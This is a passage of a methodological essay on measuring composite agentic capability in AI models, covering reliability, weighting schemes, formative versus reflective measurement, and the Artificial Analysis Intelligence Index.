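Error recovery items take a lot of work to build, because someone has to plant a fault and check that it works as intended. Suppose the evaluator writes only one. The composite then has nine items instead of twelve, but its error variance doubles, from 0.0425 to 0.085, and its reliability falls from 0.89 to 0.81. Adding three tool use items to bring the total back to twelve only lowers the error variance to 0.079, because most of the error comes from the single error recovery item, which carries a third of the weight.

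All of these figures assume independent errors, and there are many reasons to doubt that assumption for agent tests. For example, every item may run in the same harness, under the same time limit, on the same afternoon. Suppose that 0.05 of each item's error variance of 0.51 comes from a source that affects all twelve items together. Averaging reduces the rest to 0.46/12 = 0.038 but leaves the shared part unchanged, so the total error variance is 0.088, about twice the original figure. The shared error also makes the items correlate more strongly, so they look like better measures than they are. Stratified alpha would rise to 0.91 while the true reliability fell to 0.80. Adding items would not expose the problem, but repeating the tests on other days or in other harnesses might, if the evaluator wants the score to hold across those conditions.

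Error in the composite also makes its relations to other variables look weaker. If the outcome is measured without error, the observed correlation between the composite and the outcome is the true correlation times the square root of the composite's reliability. At a reliability of 0.89, a true correlation of 0.60 is observed as 0.57. Van Riel and colleagues demonstrate this weakening in a simulation with a less reliable composite. They set the true effect on the composite at 0.400 and the composite's effect on an outcome at 0.600. When they treated the component scores as error-free, they estimated these effects at 0.335 and 0.502. Their own method, which corrects for the composite's unreliability, recovered the true values.

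Using alpha for that correction gives too high a value. Dividing 0.57 by the square root of 0.73 gives 0.66, but the true figure is 0.60. If the skills are uncorrelated, alpha is zero and the correction would divide by zero.

### What the average hides

Suppose an evaluator has measured a model's tool use, planning and error recovery without any measurement error, and each score is the model's chance of success at a step that needs that skill. One model scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on the three skills, and another scores 0.7 on each. Both average 0.70, so a composite with equal weights gives them the same score.

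Suppose both models attempt an end-to-end task that needs all three skills and is scored only on the final result. If success on each skill is independent, the probability of completing the task is the product of the three success rates. This is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.243 for the uneven model and 0.7³ = 0.343 for the even one, so the even model completes about 41% more of these tasks. For a given average, the product is highest when the skills are equal.

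Independence is a strong assumption, because a hard task may well be hard at every step. If the failures overlap as much as possible, each model's success rate equals its score on its weakest skill, and the gap widens, with rates of 0.3 and 0.7. If they overlap as little as possible, both models have a success rate of 0.1. So even the full profile doesn't determine the result of an end-to-end task, though it is far more informative than the average.

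The uneven model does better on tasks where any one of the three skills is enough. If the successes are again independent, it succeeds 99.3% of the time and the even model 97.3%. Adding up skills with fixed weights assumes that strength in one makes up for weakness in another at a constant rate, which is not true of either kind of task.

The same assumption distorts developers' incentives. Raising the uneven model's error recovery from 0.3 to 0.4 increases its average by 0.033, and so does raising its tool use from 0.9 to 1. But on tasks that need all three skills, the first change adds 8.1 percentage points to the model's success rate, while the second adds only 2.7. A developer judged on the average therefore has no reason to prefer improving error recovery.

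## Where the weights come from

Most of the examples so far weighted tool use, planning and error recovery equally, but the model doesn't require this. An evaluator can take the weights from the definition of the broad capability, set them equal by default, derive them from the correlations among the subskills, or fit them to predict an outcome.

The choice can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, one model scored 90, 60 and 30 on the three skills, and the other scored 30, 60 and 90. Suppose that across all the models tested, the three scores have the same spread, tool use and planning correlate at 0.7, and error recovery correlates at 0.1 with each of them.

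| Source of the weights | Tool use | Planning | Error recovery | 90/60/30 model | 30/60/90 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition (unattended work) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 52.5 | 67.5 |
| Equal by default | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 60 | 60 |
| Correlations (first principal component) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 70 | 50 |
| Prediction of success in supervised jobs | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 72 | 48 |
| Prediction of success in overnight jobs | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 48 | 72 |

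The principal-component weights follow from the correlations. The weights for the definition and the two predictions are invented for illustration.

### What each choice assumes

An evaluator who defines agentic capability as fitness for unattended work might give error recovery half the weight, because nobody is there to fix the agent's mistakes. If planning gets a quarter, one point of error recovery counts as much as two points of planning, and the evaluator has to defend that ratio. Experts can help by comparing the components two at a time, though the weights then depend on which experts the evaluator asks. Van Riel and colleagues mention one such method, the analytic hierarchy process, as a source of weights.

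Even equal weights set an exchange rate between skills, one point for one point. The usual defence of them is that weights hardly matter when the skills are correlated, which is true if the correlations are high enough. If all three skills correlated with each other at 0.9, the composites in the last two rows of the table would correlate at 0.98. With the correlations assumed here, they correlate at only 0.68.

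The weights can also matter when the ranking of models is stable. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used benchmark scores to build a quality-adjusted price index for AI services. Excluding benchmarks flagged for contamination, which gives them a weight of zero, barely changed the ranking of models (the agreement was 0.998). But it moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, when the measured fall in prices was only 0.73. The index changed this much because it depends on the distances between models, which a ranking ignores.

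The first principal component is the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the variance in a set of standardized scores. Its weights satisfy R·w = λ·w, where R is the table of correlations and λ is a constant, here the component's variance. Tool use and planning have the same correlations, so they get the same weight a, and error recovery gets b:

1.7a + 0.1b = λa
0.2a + b = λb

The solution with the largest λ has b/a = 0.27, which gives the weights in the table. If error recovery were uncorrelated with the other two skills, its weight would be zero, even if it were essential to the definition. Giving more weight to skills whose scores correlate with the others suits a reflective model, but a formative definition doesn't require it.

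Evaluators can also learn a scale from score data without principal components, as the research group Epoch AI does for its Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a statistical model estimates each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which developed the approach, assumes that accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with capability until a benchmark becomes too easy. Using such a scale also assumes that one dimension is enough to describe the models. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* notes that a model's score changes when other models are added to the data.

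An evaluator can fit the weights to an outcome by regressing it on the subskill scores. This is the natural choice when the only goal is to predict that outcome, but the gain over a general-purpose score may be modest. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used regression to predict how 260 agent configurations would perform across six benchmarks. The predictors included measures of how the agents coordinated. The regression explained 37.3% of the variance in cross-validation with a general-purpose capability score, and 41.3% with a capability measure grounded in the tasks.

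### When a new outcome changes the construct

In the last two rows of the table, "agentic capability" means mostly tool use and planning in one case and mostly error recovery in the other, even though the evaluator changed only the outcome. This is called interpretational confounding, which occurs when the estimates give a construct a different meaning from the one the researcher assigned to it. Howell, Breivik and Wilcox (2007), in *Reconsidering Formative Measurement*, consider it a particular danger for formative models and recommend reflective measurement whenever possible. Planning skill is less vulnerable to this because it has several items of its own, and the correlations among them largely determine its loadings whichever outcome the evaluator studies.

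Bollen (2007), in *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator*, replied that the problem comes from using a wrong model. Here the ratios are 5:4:1 and 1:1:3, which breaks the rule of equal proportions from the earlier sections, so a model with a single construct in the middle is wrong. Unstable weights are therefore a useful warning for anyone who thinks the subskills cause some further property. They are less useful for a pure composite, which has no true weights to estimate from the data.

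Chance would also make the estimated weights unstable, even if the statistical model were right. Suppose the weights for supervised jobs are the true regression coefficients, in standard deviations. With 36 AI models, an estimate of planning's coefficient of 0.40 would have a standard error of about 0.13, so it could easily fall anywhere from 0.15 to 0.65. AI evaluators often have no more models than that, and many come from the same few developers.

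*Problems with formative and higher-order reflective variables* (Lee and Cadogan, 2013) concludes that researchers should specify the weights as part of the construct's definition. Agentic capability then means the same thing whichever outcome an evaluator compares it with. This seems right for a composite, since a definition that lists the components without their weights is incomplete.

Under the same assumptions, the fitted weights explain 72% of the variance in supervised success, while the weights defined for unattended work explain 45%. For overnight jobs, the kind of work the definition was meant for, the two sets of weights predict almost equally well, at 54% and 53%.

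The evaluator also can no longer use data to settle an argument about the weights. If the evaluator later revises the weights, the old and new scores measure different things, so a trend across the revision has no clear meaning.

### Nominal and effective weights

Even a carefully written definition may not weight subskills as its author expects, because a subskill's nominal weight can differ from its effective weight. The nominal weight is the number in the formula, and the effective weight is how much the subskill contributes to differences in the total among a particular group of models.

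Suppose the three skills have equal nominal weights and are uncorrelated, but the standard deviations of their scores are 5 points for tool use, 20 for planning and 10 for error recovery. The variances are 25, 400 and 100, which add up to 525. Tool use accounts for about 5% of the variance in the total, planning for 76% and error recovery for 19%. One point of tool use adds as much to the total as one point of planning, but the models differ much less in tool use than in planning, so their ranking depends mostly on planning.

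Standardizing the scores, so that each has a standard deviation of 1, removes this difference. But as Beauducel and Kock (2026) point out in *Purely analytic composites*, following earlier work by Oswald, Putka and Ock, the contributions are still unequal if some skills correlate more strongly with each other than others do. With the correlations assumed above and equal weights on the standardized scores, tool use and planning each correlate at 0.82 with the total, and error recovery correlates at 0.55. Squaring these correlations shows that tool use and planning each share 67.5% of their variance with the total, while error recovery shares only 30%.

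As a correction, Beauducel and Kock propose multiplying the intended weights W by the inverse of the correlation table R, so that the composite's weights are proportional to R⁻¹·W. Each component's correlation with the composite is then proportional to its intended weight. If the designer wants one component to share four times as much variance with the composite as another, its intended weight should be twice as large.

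The test used simulated data with five indicators, two of which had double weight. When the correlations among the indicators were nearly identical, an ordinary weighted sum gave those two the intended fourfold share. When the correlations varied widely, the ordinary sum did not give them that share, but the corrected composite still did.

In the running example, the three skills contribute equally only when their weights are in the ratio 3:3:5, which gives error recovery 45% of the weight. Principal component analysis of the same correlations would give error recovery the least weight.

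The correction is exact, but it can produce strange definitions. Suppose planning correlated at 0.7 with both of the other skills, and those two correlated at 0.2 with each other. Equal contributions would then require weights of 0.75 for tool use, 0.75 for error recovery and −0.5 for planning. A model that improved only at planning would score lower on agentic capability. The corrected weights also change whenever new models change the correlations, so a model's score could change even if the model hasn't.

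Beauducel and Kock suggest using their method for exchange-traded funds, where an investor may want each kind of asset to contribute a set share of the risk. Such an investor cares about variance. Someone defining a capability usually cares more about how much a point of each skill is worth, and can control this by choosing a meaningful scale for each subskill before setting the weights. If the standard deviations and correlations are also published, readers can work out the effective weights.

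### How researchers estimate the weights

Researchers who estimate the weights of a reflective-formative construct from data often use partial least squares (PLS), a family of methods that represents every construct as a weighted sum of scores. Sarstedt, Hair and colleagues (2019) write in *How to Specify, Estimate, and Validate Higher-Order Constructs in PLS-SEM* that researchers are often confused about how to specify, estimate and validate these models. The main difficulty is that the broad construct has no items of its own.

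Under the **repeated indicators** approach, the researcher uses every item twice. If agentic capability has three subskills with four items each, the four planning items are indicators of planning, and all twelve items are also indicators of agentic capability. The program then estimates both levels at once. Van Riel and colleagues warn that reusing the items can create artificial correlations among the errors. The approach also hides the influence of any outside cause on the composite, because the subskills already account for all its variance. A rarely used hybrid approach avoids reusing items by assigning half of each subskill's items to the subskill and the other half to the broad construct.

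With the **two-stage** approach, the researcher first estimates the subskills without the broad construct and saves a score for each. The three scores then become the indicators of agentic capability in a second model, which also contains that capability's assumed causes and outcomes. In the setting that van Riel and colleagues recommend as a first choice, the program finds the weights by regression on those causes and outcomes. Because the weights come from prediction, they are subject to interpretational confounding.

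Both approaches, and the hybrid, are inconsistent, meaning their estimates stay wrong however much data the researcher collects, because they treat subskill scores as exact when those scores contain item errors. A poorly measured skill predicts less than it should, so its weight tends to come out too low. Suppose the three true skills are uncorrelated and matter equally for an outcome, but the evaluator has four items each for tool use and planning and only one for error recovery, because error-recovery items are hard to write. With loadings of 0.7, the reliabilities are 0.79, 0.79 and 0.49. A regression on the standardized scores would then give error recovery 28% of the weight instead of a third.

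The **three-stage method** of van Riel and colleagues corrects for this:

1. The researcher estimates the subskills without the broad construct, using a version of PLS that corrects for measurement error, and checks whether the model fits. If it does, the researcher saves the subskill scores, their reliabilities and the corrected correlations among the subskills.
2. The saved scores become indicators of the broad construct, as in the two-stage approach. The researcher checks the fit again and uses the weights from this stage to calculate the composite's reliability with Mosier's formula.
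3. The researcher fits the model once more with the composite's reliability fixed at that value, which corrects the composite's estimated relations with its causes and outcomes. To correct the weights, the researcher adjusts each subskill's correlation with the composite for unreliability and then runs a regression that uses the corrected correlations from the first stage.

The simulation by van Riel and colleagues compared all of these methods. Its 100 artificial observations matched the correlations of the true model exactly, so any error in the estimates came from the method, not from chance.

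| Method | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Effect on the composite | Effect of the composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| Repeated indicators | 0.275 | 0.597 | 0.550 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| Hybrid | 0.205 | 0.449 | 0.409 | 0.084 | 0.470 |
| Two-stage | 0.302 | 0.532 | 0.604 | 0.335 | 0.502 |
| Three-stage | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.600 |

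The two-stage weights were nearly right, and most of the error was in the estimated effects. Gilbert similarly concludes in *How Measurement Affects Causal Inference* that, in scoring tests and surveys, the weakening of effects by measurement error usually matters more than the choice of scoring weights.

The differences also appeared in real data when Van Riel and colleagues reanalysed answers from 200 shoppers about a store's image. The reanalysis treated image as a composite of the store's staff, layout and merchandise. A variant of repeated indicators gave merchandise a weight of 0.579 and staff 0.390, which suggests that merchandise matters much more than staff. The three-stage method gave them nearly equal weights of 0.509 and 0.480.

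The three-stage method removes the inconsistency but not the interpretational confounding. It finds the right weights for the causes and outcomes in the model, but a model with different causes and outcomes would still give different weights. An evaluator who agrees with Lee and Cadogan can enter predefined weights at the second stage, which van Riel and colleagues allow, and use the rest of the method only to correct for measurement error.

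### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, is one of the best-known composites in AI. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes it as a "composite measure of model capabilities across tasks reflecting real-world usage today". Version 5.0.1, current since November 2026, is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories.

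| Category | Evaluation | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work (25%) | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Long office projects with many files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks in a command-line terminal | 10% |
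| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Research workflows in a terminal | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions: 10% for accuracy, 5% for not making things up | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Expert-level reasoning and knowledge | 10% |

Artificial Analysis sets these weights itself. According to its published method, it derives none of them from correlations or from a regression on an outcome. It weights the categories equally, apparently by default, as with the AGI score in a later section. The unequal weights within categories are judgements that are part of the index's definition.

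Those judgements have changed quickly. The January 2026 version also had four equal categories. In June, Artificial Analysis shifted the index towards agentic tasks, with 34% for agents, 24% each for coding and scientific reasoning, and 18% for general ability. GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, had the largest weight of any evaluation in June, at 20%. Its weight had fallen to 10% by September, and in October Artificial Analysis removed it from the index and returned the four categories to 25% each.

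Each revision changes what "intelligence" means in the index, much as changing the outcome does when a regression sets the weights. The January revision lowered the top scores from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. In October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weights model (one whose parameters are published or due to be published) grew from 3 points to 12. Artificial Analysis announced that open-weights models "fall further behind in v5", but harder tests can widen a gap without any model getting better or worse. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka (2026) warns that differences between versions may reflect the tests as well as the models, so the gallery of AI models described there keeps scores from different versions apart.

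Artificial Analysis gives sensible reasons for the changes, but some of them don't concern how important the skills are. It dropped some tests because the best models had nearly mastered them. In September it also doubled the weight of private, held-out test data to 40% to make the index harder to game, and the October version raised it to 60%. Private questions make a score more trustworthy without making the skill more important, so if they determine the weights, the definition drifts towards skills that are easy to test in private. It is cleaner to replace a weak test with a better one for the same skill and leave the weight unchanged. Artificial Analysis did this with its physics test and with Humanity's Last Exam, whose replacements kept their 10%.

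The effective weights also differ from the published ones. FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science each count for 15% of the index. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 points, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 32. The two scored 46% and 28% on FrontierCode, which contributes 2.7 points to the 26-point difference between them. On Terminal-Bench-Science they scored 59% and 13%, which contributes 6.9 points. The science test therefore accounts for about 27% of the difference and the coding test for about 10%, even though their published weights are equal.

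AA-Briefcase has a further hidden weight, which comes from how its scores are scaled. Its results are Elo ratings, based largely on head-to-head comparisons, and Artificial Analysis converts them to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. With the published weight of 15%, a lead of 100 Elo points therefore adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that to 1.5 points without changing the published weight.

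Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for particular professions, which combine many of the same tests in different proportions. It bases the weights on how often each capability appears in real tasks in the field. AutomationBench-AA counts for 35% of the index for strategy and operations but only 5% of the legal index. These weights are better justified than four equal weights because they follow from a stated purpose. But frequency is an imperfect guide to importance. An agent in a law firm may rarely encounter a fault that could destroy a client's records, but how it responds could matter more than a hundred routine tasks.

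## Whether a composite capability can be a cause or an effect

People write that "more compute raised agentic capability", which treats agentic capability as an effect, and that "agentic capability raises productivity", which treats it as a cause. (Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model.) But if agentic capability is a weighted sum of tool use, planning and error recovery, C = Σ w_i·η_i, it's not obvious how compute could act on that sum or how the sum could affect productivity.

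### Agentic capability as an effect

Cadogan and Lee (2013), in *Improper use of formative endogenous variables*, object to the way researchers treat formative variables as outcomes. Their argument relies on a view of causation that Lee, Cadogan and Chamberlain (2014), in *Material and Efficient Cause Interpretations of the Formative Model*, spell out. Applied to AI, it runs roughly like this:

1. "Agentic capability" refers either to a separate property that the subskills help to produce, or to a composite that consists of them.
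2. If it is a separate property and the subskills are its only indicators, any score an evaluator can calculate is a combination of subskills. A study of compute and that score tells us about a composite, and nothing about the separate property.
3. If it is a composite, it can't change unless a subskill changes, so compute can affect it only by affecting subskills.
4. Many different sets of changes in the subskills add up to the same change in the composite.
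5. Researchers should therefore state and test claims about what raises agentic capability one subskill at a time.

The claim about a separate property depends on the disturbance ζ, which covers everything the listed subskills leave out. Suppose ζ includes keeping track of a goal over a long task. If more compute raised the average of the three subskills by 0.2 but lowered ζ by 0.3, the property would fall by 0.1 while the score rose by 0.2, and we could not detect the fall from subskill data alone.

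An evaluator could instead try to estimate the property from its outcomes. *Studying Socioeconomic Status* describes a model that does this for social status, with prosociality (a tendency to help others) and depression as the outcomes. Status then becomes whatever variance those two outcomes share. Estimating the effect of compute this way would measure its effect on the overlap between two outcomes, which may not be what anyone means by agentic capability. Lee and Cadogan point out more generally that a model can be statistically identified without showing what its formative latent variable is.

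If agentic capability is a composite, the argument about its causes rests on Aristotle's distinction between material and efficient causes. A material cause is what a thing consists of, such as the flour in bread. An efficient cause is something separate that brings about a change, such as the baker. Lee and colleagues give the example of a company's advertising expenditure, which is the sum of what it spends on television, radio and newspapers. Spending more on television increases the total because television spending is part of the total, not because it acts on it from outside. In the same way, better error recovery is part of what having a higher C means, rather than a separate cause of it.

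Compute, though, is separate from C, and it could change C by changing the parts without contradicting the argument. "More compute raised agentic capability" can therefore be true, just as a pay rise can increase a household's income. Cadogan and Lee have a good case that such a statement explains little, and they warn that theories at this level "can verge on the superficial".

### Estimating the effect of compute

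An evaluator who wants to estimate the effect on C can easily get zero by mistake. Suppose the evaluator regresses C on the three subskills and on compute, z:

C = b_1·η_1 + b_2·η_2 + b_3·η_3 + b_z·z + residual

A regression picks the coefficients that minimize the squared residuals. Setting each b_i equal to w_i and b_z to zero makes every residual zero, and no other choice does unless one predictor is an exact combination of the others. Compute therefore gets a coefficient of zero, however strongly it affects the subskills, and so would training data or any other variable. This is also why the previous section's simulation showed no effect on the composite under the repeated indicators approach.

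A coefficient above zero wouldn't prove a direct effect either. For example, a composite might contain only one skill, measured twice with separate sets of items, each with a reliability of 0.79. If compute correlates at 0.5 with the true skill, regressing one score on the other score and compute gives compute a standardized coefficient of 0.12. The coefficient is positive even though compute has no direct effect, because compute contains information about the true skill that the error-prone score lacks.

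The repair is to leave the subskills out and regress C on compute alone. Because covariances add up, the slope is

Cov(C, z)/Var(z) = Σ w_i·Cov(η_i, z)/Var(z) = Σ w_i·a_i

where a_i is the slope of subskill i on compute. Suppose each doubling of compute moves tool use by 0.5, planning by 0.2 and error recovery by −0.1. With equal weights, C moves by (0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1)/3 = 0.2.

The a_i must be total effects, which include any influence that passes through another subskill. In an earlier example, each point of tool use added half a point of error recovery. If that holds here, the gain of 0.5 in tool use adds 0.25 to error recovery. Since error recovery falls by 0.1 overall, the direct effect of compute on it must be −0.35. An evaluator who controlled for tool use would get this direct effect, and using it in the sum would give 0.12 instead of 0.2.

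These slopes are causal effects of compute only if compute isn't correlated with other factors that affect the results. Developers that can afford more compute may also have better data and better engineers, in which case a slope across released models combines the effects of all three. Training otherwise identical models with different amounts of compute would isolate the effect of compute.

Even when 0.2 is the right answer, it does not show that error recovery declined. A better harness that raised all three skills by 0.2 would have the same effect on C, but a company planning to run agents overnight would much prefer the harness. The figure also depends on the weights. Under the previous section's weights for unattended work, which give error recovery half the total, the gain from compute falls to 0.125. If error recovery had more than 78% of the weight and the other two skills shared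 the rest equally, compute would lower agentic capability.

When every subskill moves in the same direction, C moves in that direction too, as long as the weights are positive. Otherwise, the direction of the change in C can depend on the weights, so studies should report the effect on each subskill alongside the effect on C. *Cadogan & Lee's (2010) Suggestion for Measuring Endogenous Formative Variables* related causes to each dimension of a formative construct, instead of to the whole, in a study of the development of customer relationship management systems, and found this approach useful.

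### Agentic capability as a cause

Productivity is separate from agentic capability, so saying that agentic capability raises productivity doesn't confuse a part with a whole. But a given gain in agentic capability may affect productivity differently depending on which skill produced it.

A composite capability C can be a cause only if the proportionality constraint from the earlier sections holds. If subskills influence outcome k only through C, subskill i has the effect β_k·w_i, so the effects of any two subskills i and j have the ratio w_i/w_j for every outcome.

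Sometimes there is good reason to expect it to hold. Franke and colleagues use the example of beer, wine and spirits as components of alcohol consumption. If the outcomes are signs of intoxication, each drink should matter in proportion to the alcohol in it. If the outcome is a hangover, the colour of the drink may matter as well, and the evaluator might need to count light and dark drinks instead.

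For agentic capability, the counterpart of alcohol would be a single quantity through which all three skills affect the outcomes, such as the number of steps an agent completes without help. But an evaluator could measure that number directly, and it would be a separate property that the skills cause rather than a weighted sum of them.

Without such a quantity, the effect of one more point of agentic capability has no single value. Suppose C has the weights for unattended work: 0.25 for tool use, 0.25 for planning and 0.5 for error recovery. Each skill has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlations are those of the previous section. Suppose also that the prediction weights given there are the true effects on success, so that tool use, planning and error recovery have effects of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in supervised jobs and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 in overnight jobs. An agent can then gain 0.1 on C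 in several ways:

| Source of the 0.1 gain in C | Change in supervised success | Change in overnight success |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use rises by 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Planning rises by 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Error recovery rises by 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Prediction from a regression on C alone | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The prediction from C is roughly right for overnight jobs whichever skill improves, but for supervised jobs the actual effect can be ten times larger for one skill than for another. The 0.09 is an average that reflects how the skills happen to vary together across the models tested, and it doesn't describe any of the three improvements well.

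### Testing the composite against its parts

With weights fixed in advance, an evaluator can test the composite by comparing two regressions for each outcome, one on C alone and one on the subskills separately. For m subskills and n AI models, the test statistic is

F = [(R²_parts − R²_C)/(m − 1)] / [(1 − R²_parts)/(n − m − 1)]

where R² is the share of the outcome's variance that a regression explains. Suppose a sample of 36 models matched the example exactly. For supervised jobs, R² is 71.8% for the parts and 45.4% for C, as in the previous section, so F is about 15, far above the 5% cut-off of about 3.3. For overnight jobs, the figures are 54.4% and 52.8%, and F is only about 0.6. The composite passes for overnight jobs although its weights are in the ratio 1:1:2 and the true effects are 1:1:3. With 36 models, the test isn't sensitive enough to detect that difference.

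If the evaluator estimates the weights, a single outcome can't test the composite, because that outcome's coefficients can always serve as the weights. With K outcomes and m skills, estimated weights leave (K − 1)(m − 1) restrictions to test, compared with K(m − 1) for fixed weights.

One advantage of testing with estimated weights is that measurement error in the subskills doesn't invalidate the test. In the previous section's example, the skill with only one item got too little weight, although all three skills mattered equally. If the composite carries all the influence and the item errors are unrelated to the outcomes, that shortfall is the same for every outcome. Given enough data, a test of equal weights would wrongly reject the composite, but a test of whether the ratio of the weights is the same for all outcomes would not.

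Real data can violate the constraint badly. In the corporate citizenship study, when all influence had to pass through the overall construct, a company's economic conduct had an estimated effect of 0.33 on business performance and 0.42 on employee commitment. When Franke and colleagues let economic conduct act directly, the effects were 0.49 and 0.34, so the larger effect was on business performance instead.

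The result can also change when researchers add an outcome. Using data on 204 business-school graduates, Franke and colleagues combined features of a job, such as feedback and autonomy, into one construct. Autonomy had proportional effects on job satisfaction and liking the supervisor. But when they added intention to quit, autonomy affected it less than the model required, even though the usual fit index was still 0.99. Similarly, an evaluator who showed that an agentic composite predicts coding speed and code quality in the right proportions would still have no evidence that the proportions hold for security incidents.

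Franke and colleagues call it logically inconsistent to keep C in a model that fails the test and add direct effects for the subskills that cause the failure, because this estimates the effect of the construct while holding part of it constant. In the running example, the coefficient of C is 2.0 when the evaluator regresses supervised success on C, planning and error recovery, but 0.2 when the additional predictors are tool use and planning. Once two skills are fixed, C can change only through the third, so the coefficient attributed to agentic capability is just the rescaled effect of the omitted skill.

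### Edwards's criticism and the replies

Edwards concludes from problems like these that researchers should abandon formative measurement. He compares a formative construct to a survey question that asks for a single rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness. Survey designers would split the question into three, because nobody could tell what a given rating meant. He thinks that merging the three answers afterward brings the same ambiguity back. His complaint is fair for a leaderboard that shows only C, but publishing the subskill scores beside C largely removes the ambiguity.

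His objection to treating inputs as error-free doesn't apply to the reflective-formative hierarchy, because he recommends giving each input several reflective measures, and the hierarchy's lower level already does this.

Edwards's advice for the upper level depends on whether the general construct exists separately from its facets. If it does, he recommends measuring it directly, for example by agreement with the statement "In general, I am satisfied with my job". For agentic capability, a direct measure might be an engineer's overall rating of how well an agent works alone. If the construct is only a combination of its facets, he would remove it from the model and relate the facets jointly to the outcomes.

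*Avoiding measurement dogma* (Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues, 2011) cites several studies in which a larger number of specific variables gave better prediction and understanding than a few global ones. A regression on the parts always explains at least as much of the data used to fit it as a regression on their weighted sum. But this advantage may disappear on new cases, because estimating more coefficients from a few dozen AI models makes the results more sensitive to chance. So the parts are the better choice for explanation, but with so few models a composite may sometimes predict as well or better.

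*In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2017) answers seven common criticisms of these indicators, including most of those that Edwards makes. It argues that critics often fail to distinguish causal-formative indicators, which affect a latent variable, from composite-formative ones. It also finds that some criticisms rest on circular arguments, and that some treat problems common to all indicators as specific to formative ones.

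Their distinction answers several objections to causal indicators. One is that the construct doesn't exist apart from its indicators, but perceived health does. Another is that researchers should set the coefficients in advance, but if the indicators have real effects, those effects can be estimated. The distinction also helps with interpretational confounding, for the reason Bollen gave in the previous section. These defenses don't apply to agentic capability if it is a composite, because it then doesn't exist apart from its indicators and has no true weights.

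Lee and colleagues, answering an earlier defence of formative models, had already argued that once the indicators cause something separate, the model is an ordinary causal model, not a formative one. They are probably right that it shouldn't be called formative, but an evaluator who thinks the subskills produce some further property can still test that claim, whatever the model is called.

A composite can be defended against the same objections only by accepting them. It doesn't exist apart from its parts, its weights have to come from its definition, and it mixes several dimensions because its purpose is to combine them. This defense justifies using the composite as a summary, but doesn't give it any causal influence beyond that of its parts.

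The proportionality objection also applies to reflective constructs. If one planning skill affects scores on both the errands puzzle and the project schedule, anything that improves the scores only by improving planning must improve them in the ratio of their loadings. Longer thinking time and better training data, for example, would have to produce the same ratio if both worked only through planning. A violation is therefore evidence against a particular model rather than against formative indicators in general.

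The consequence of a violation depends on the kind of indicator. If the subskills are causal indicators, the evaluator has the causal structure wrong and needs to change it. If they are parts of a composite, the definition of C can stay, but C does not adequately summarize their effects on those outcomes. Bollen and Bauldry allow for this by drawing a separate composite for each outcome, with different weights on the same indicators. An evaluator could similarly publish one index for supervised work and another for overnight work.

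### Uses that need no causal claim

Lee and colleagues accept composites whose definition specifies both the components and the rule for combining them. Researchers can calculate such a score, average it over a sample, and compare groups or years. For example, they can legitimately report that this year's models score ten points higher on average than last year's, whatever produced the gain.

A composite can also rank models, and readers can often check how much the ranking depends on the weights. The earlier pair of models scored 90/60/30 and 30/60/90 on tool use, planning and error recovery, so the second model leads by 60 × (error recovery weight − tool use weight). Readers who know which of those two skills matters more to them can rank the pair without knowing the exact weights.

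When a buyer is choosing between models, the weights can express what the buyer wants. A company that values a point of error recovery twice as much as a point of either of the other two skills can use the weights for unattended work and choose the model with the higher total. The company has to accept that strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another at a fixed rate, but it doesn't have to believe that agentic capability causes anything.

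Once people act on a published score, the score has effects. Suppose the company licenses only agents that score at least 65. The 30/60/90 model qualifies with 67.5, and the 90/60/30 model fails with 52.5. The company's rule uses only the total, so the subskills count in proportion to their weights, and a point of error recovery brings an agent twice as far towards the threshold as a point of planning. But the cause of the decision is the published number, so an agent that reached 65 only because test questions had leaked would also get the licence.

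## The rival model: a broad capability that causes the subskills

In the rival model, agentic capability is a real property of an AI system, and having more of it makes the system better at tool use, planning and error recovery. This is a Type I construct, reflective at both levels. Its upper level is a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among many different tests. A composite, by contrast, sums up a system's subskills but has no influence beyond theirs.

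### What a reflective upper level predicts

The lower level stays the same, with each subskill η_i causing the scores on its own items. The upper level becomes

η_i = κ_i·g + δ_i

Here g is the general factor, κ_i (kappa) is how strongly subskill i depends on it, and δ_i (delta) is the part of the subskill that g doesn't affect. If g and every subskill have a variance of 1, and the δ's are unrelated to g and to each other, then subskills i and j correlate at κ_i·κ_j, by the same algebra that gave λ_1·λ_2 for two planning items. If every κ is 0.77, each pair of subskills correlates at about 0.6. As before, a formative model would fit any correlation.

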